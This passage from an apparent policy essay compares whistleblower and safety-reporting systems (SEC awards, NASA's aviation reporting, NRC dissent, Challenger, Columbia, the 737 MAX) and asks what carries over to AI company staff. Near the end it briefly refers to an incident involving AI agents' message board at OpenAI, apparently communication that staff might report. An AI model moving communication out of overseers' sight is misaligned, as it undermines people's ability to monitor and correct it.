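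Reducing the cost of losing a job can also encourage workers to report problems. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when US unemployment benefits rose sharply, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, so many of the extra complaints were evidently well founded. The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. This suggests that workers there already knew about the dangers but had kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs.

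### The SEC's awards

Since 2010, the SEC has paid for information too. If someone volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the agency pays them 10 to 30% of what it collects. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* gives the recent figures:

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Total awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | 784 |
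| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | About $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | About $158 million | 348 |

Awards went to 65 people in 2026 and averaged about $2.4 million per person. The average is misleading because a few awards are very large. The SEC (2021) describes a $114 million award to a person who had repeatedly raised the problem internally and suffered serious personal and professional hardship.

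Most people who send a tip to the SEC receive nothing. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency gave awards to 48 people that year and refused 275. One successful whistleblower got no money because the SEC had not yet collected any. The number of tips is a poor measure of how many people have something to report, since two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips.

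Employers sometimes object that rewards tempt staff to bypass internal channels. Stubben and Welch found some support for this: accounting problems made up a smaller share of hotline reports after the SEC began offering rewards. But the share could also have fallen because staff reported more of other kinds of problems. The SEC tries to limit bypassing by allowing a larger award for people who use their company's own system, though it doesn't require them to do so.

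### Is it riskier to report internally?

According to figures AIWI cites, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had the whistleblowers in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. Both figures are less reliable than they seem.

The 75% figure comes from the SEC's annual report for 2021. About 60% of that year's 108 award recipients were current or former insiders. Over 75% of those insiders had either raised their concerns internally or known that the company was already aware of the violations, according to the report as quoted by the law firm Jackson Lewis. So the figure includes people who may have told nobody at work, and it covers about 49 of the 108 recipients, or 45%.

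It is also out of date, and JD Supra reports that the SEC has since stopped publishing the measure. But the law firm Outten & Golden says that most of the insiders who received awards in 2024 had first tried to report internally, so the general point probably still holds.

The 95% figure matches a count in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, and does not seem to come from the SEC. They read published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's whistleblower awards. In 19 cases, the employer was found to have illegally retaliated. In 18 of those, or 95%, the employee had reported only internally. If one of those 18 employees had gone to the government instead, the figure would have been 89%.

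A larger group of 102 cases, including some the employee had not won, gave a similar result. In 91% the employee had reported only internally, in 5% only to the government and in 4% to both. Stephen Kohn, a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers, used the results to argue that Congress should extend Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report internally (Schweller, 2024, *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases*). The count may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how risky internal reporting is, because it leaves out everyone who reported a problem and suffered no retaliation.

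The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Year in Review* cites an older US survey in which 21% of employees who reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation. If 950 employees reported wrongdoing only to their company, 50 reported it only to a regulator, and 20% of each group suffered retaliation, there would be 190 cases among those who told the company and 10 among those who told the regulator. Internal reporters would make up 95% of the cases, even though both groups faced the same risk.

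Changing the assumptions shows how little the 95% reveals:

| Reported to the company | Reported to a regulator | Risk for internal reporters | Risk for those who told a regulator | Internal reporters' share of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 20% | 20% | 95% |
| 950 | 50 | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| 750 | 250 | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| 750 | 250 | 20% | 3% | 95% |

In the second row, going to the regulator is twice as risky as reporting internally, yet 90% of the retaliation falls on people who reported internally. In the last row, reporting internally is more than six times as risky as going to the regulator. Nobody can tell which row is closest to the truth without knowing how many people use each route.

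The SEC's 75%, which would point to the last row, can't fill the gap because it covers only people who went to the SEC and won an award. It leaves out the far larger number who told only their employer. About a sixth of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied, or over 300,000 from about 1,000 companies, concerned business integrity or accounting. The SEC receives fewer than 30,000 tips a year from everyone. If well over 95% of reports are internal and 95% of the retaliation follows internal reports, internal reporting would be the safer choice.

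Court decisions are also a poor sample of retaliation, because an engineer whose manager stops inviting her to meetings is unlikely to sue. Researchers would learn more by asking a random sample of employees whether they had reported a concern, to whom, and what happened to them afterwards. An AI company could add those questions to its staff survey.

### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

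In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way after misunderstanding similar approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning those at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted pilots to report such near misses. But it could also suspend their licences, so they had little reason to confess to it. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

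1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the person to ask questions.
3. They send back the strip, stamped with the date, and remove anything from the report that could identify the person.
4. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and add the anonymous report to a public database.

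The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns about a mistake another way, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA will then waive any fine or suspension, provided the pilot sent the report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has not broken another in the past five years. It can still put the violation on the pilot's record. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

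Aviation staff have sent NASA more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed who wrote one. Nobody knows how many crashes this has prevented. US airlines have become far safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and collision warnings also contributed. Because reports are voluntary, NASA can't use them to measure how common a problem is. The best evidence that the system works is that people who could lose their licences still trust it, and that other countries and the US railways have copied it.

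The waiver protects a pilot from the FAA but not from the airline. Many airlines therefore run a second programme, in which a committee from the company, the union and the FAA reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, the company normally retrains the employee rather than disciplining them.

### How nuclear regulators disagree with each other

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal process for employees who think it has made a technical mistake. An employee who disagrees with a draft decision can attach a written objection, which managers must answer before they sign. If the agency has already decided, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". The head of the relevant office then appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the decision. One of them is chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel examines the technical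 question and writes a report, and the office head decides what to do. The employee can appeal to one of the agency's most senior officials.

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) panel examines whether a decision was correct, whereas OpenAI's review of safety concerns checks who made the decision and what they knew. NRC staff do not have to accuse anyone of misconduct or show that anyone broke a rule.

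In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process to argue that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted the NRC to shut the plant down until its owner proved it was safe. The panel and the official who heard his appeal in September 2014 both disagreed. Peck got a detailed written answer from people who understood earthquakes, and the public could eventually read both sides. But the process took about 14 months, and the plant ran throughout.

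There is little evidence on whether the process leads to better decisions. Staff file only a few of these opinions a year, and some have said in the NRC's surveys that they fear using the process would damage their careers. Managers also choose most of the panel and make the final decision, but unlike executives at an AI company, they don't own shares in the business they are judging.

### Challenger and Columbia

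On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA by conference call not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers six months earlier that a failure could kill the crew. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any previous launch.

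NASA's booster managers challenged the advice. They had some reason to, because O-rings had also been damaged on a warm day and the engineers' data were patchy. Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, but a senior executive told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

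The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision never learned that Thiokol had first advised against launching. People with the authority to pass the objection on had heard it, but they treated the matter as settled once Thiokol reversed its advice. NASA then created a safety office whose head reported directly to its top official, and an anonymous reporting system modelled on the one for pilots. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, who had refused to sign off on the launch and later testified about it. The company gave him a senior job again only after members of Congress threatened its contracts.

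Seventeen years later, these reforms did not prevent the loss of the shuttle Columbia. A piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch on 16 January 2003. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, and his colleagues wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit so they could assess the damage. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, cancelled the request after finding no one who said the images were mandatory. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it up the chain of command. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

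The accident investigators pointed out that managers expected the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally engineers had to prove it was safe. Rocha's team needed the photographs to show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, but could not get them without first showing that the damage was serious. The investigators thought a rescue would have been risky but perhaps possible if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

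This time NASA gave engineers more independence from the managers responsible for schedules. It set up a separate engineering centre that could investigate problems in any programme, and a formal process for taking dissent as far as the head of the agency. An anonymous hotline could not have helped Rocha much, because he needed an answer within days.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots asking for it. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the software was vulnerable if a single sensor failed, according to emails that a US House committee later published. The software did have this weakness, and Boeing kept the design. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor set off the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

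The engineer had asked the right question three years early, but in one email among many. No one was required to answer it formally or tell the FAA that it had been asked. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, instead took a different concern straight to someone who could act on it. In June 2018 he wrote to Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that Boeing should pause production. They met the following month, but Campbell kept the line running. A pause might not have prevented the crashes. Official investigators blamed them mainly on the software rather than on factory faults, though Pierson has argued that production problems contributed.

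The FAA was poorly placed to hear about either concern because it had delegated much of the work of approving the plane to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who does this work, introduced penalties for managers who interfere with it and extended protection from retaliation to aircraft makers' staff. The law also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported that some employees still doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

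### What carries over to AI companies

In all three disasters, engineers had technical doubts they could not yet prove, as people worried about an AI model usually do. NASA's managers treated the lack of proof as a reason to continue. An AI company can avoid this by deciding in advance what evidence it needs to continue. This is easier in spaceflight, where engineers knew the lowest temperature at which the boosters had flown, than in AI, which has few accepted standards for how much testing is enough. Schuett notes that frontier AI risks are inherently hard to assess, so even an auditor with a clear duty to look for problems would have less to check against than an accountant does.

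Financial rewards for whistleblowers would be hard to copy in AI, because many of the dangers that worry AI staff are legal. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and a dangerous but legal test produces no penalty. The aviation and nuclear systems transfer better in this respect, because people can use them without alleging wrongdoing. For example, a pilot can report a confusing runway sign, and an NRC engineer can dispute a calculation.

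AI staff also have much more money at stake than most of the workers in these studies. US unemployment benefits, at a few hundred dollars a week in most states, would mean little to an engineer who earns $557,000 a year. Even an SEC award might not be enough. If she had a 15% chance of winning, about the success rate of claimants in 2025, the expected value of an average $2.4 million award would be $360,000. That is less than eight months' pay, and she might wait years for it. For her, the equivalent of higher unemployment benefits would be a guarantee that she could keep and sell her vested shares, and perhaps that her unvested shares would keep vesting during a dispute.

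Shares can also make staff less willing to see a problem, since everyone on a team gains if the model succeeds. But an engineer who has already sold several million dollars of shares can afford to lose her job, which few factory workers can. Researchers do not seem to have measured which effect is larger.

Small teams make anonymity harder. Hundreds of thousands of Americans hold pilot's licences, and many fly the same few types of aircraft into the same airports, so NASA can publish useful reports without revealing which pilots wrote them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and staff at OpenAI who knew about the agents' message board would have recognised a report about it even with the name removed. A neutral body could hold reports until it had several similar ones from different companies, but after a six-month delay the model in question may no longer be in use.

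The greatest difficulty in applying aviation's reporting system to AI is that most countries have no dedicated AI regulator. Pilots report safety problems to NASA because the FAA has agreed not to punish them. AI engineers don't need a licence and mainly fear their employers, so the employers would have to make that promise themselves, as airlines do in their joint programmes with unions and the FAA. Few AI staff have a union that could hold a company to its promise.

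In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could take NASA's role of collecting safety reports. It already tests frontier models, and because it cannot punish anyone, companies and their staff would be less afraid to tell it about mistakes. However, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not cover reports to the center, and it would still need a rule like the FAA's to stop other agencies from using the reports against the people who sent them. The center also relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so staff would want to know what it would do if a company asked who had made a report.
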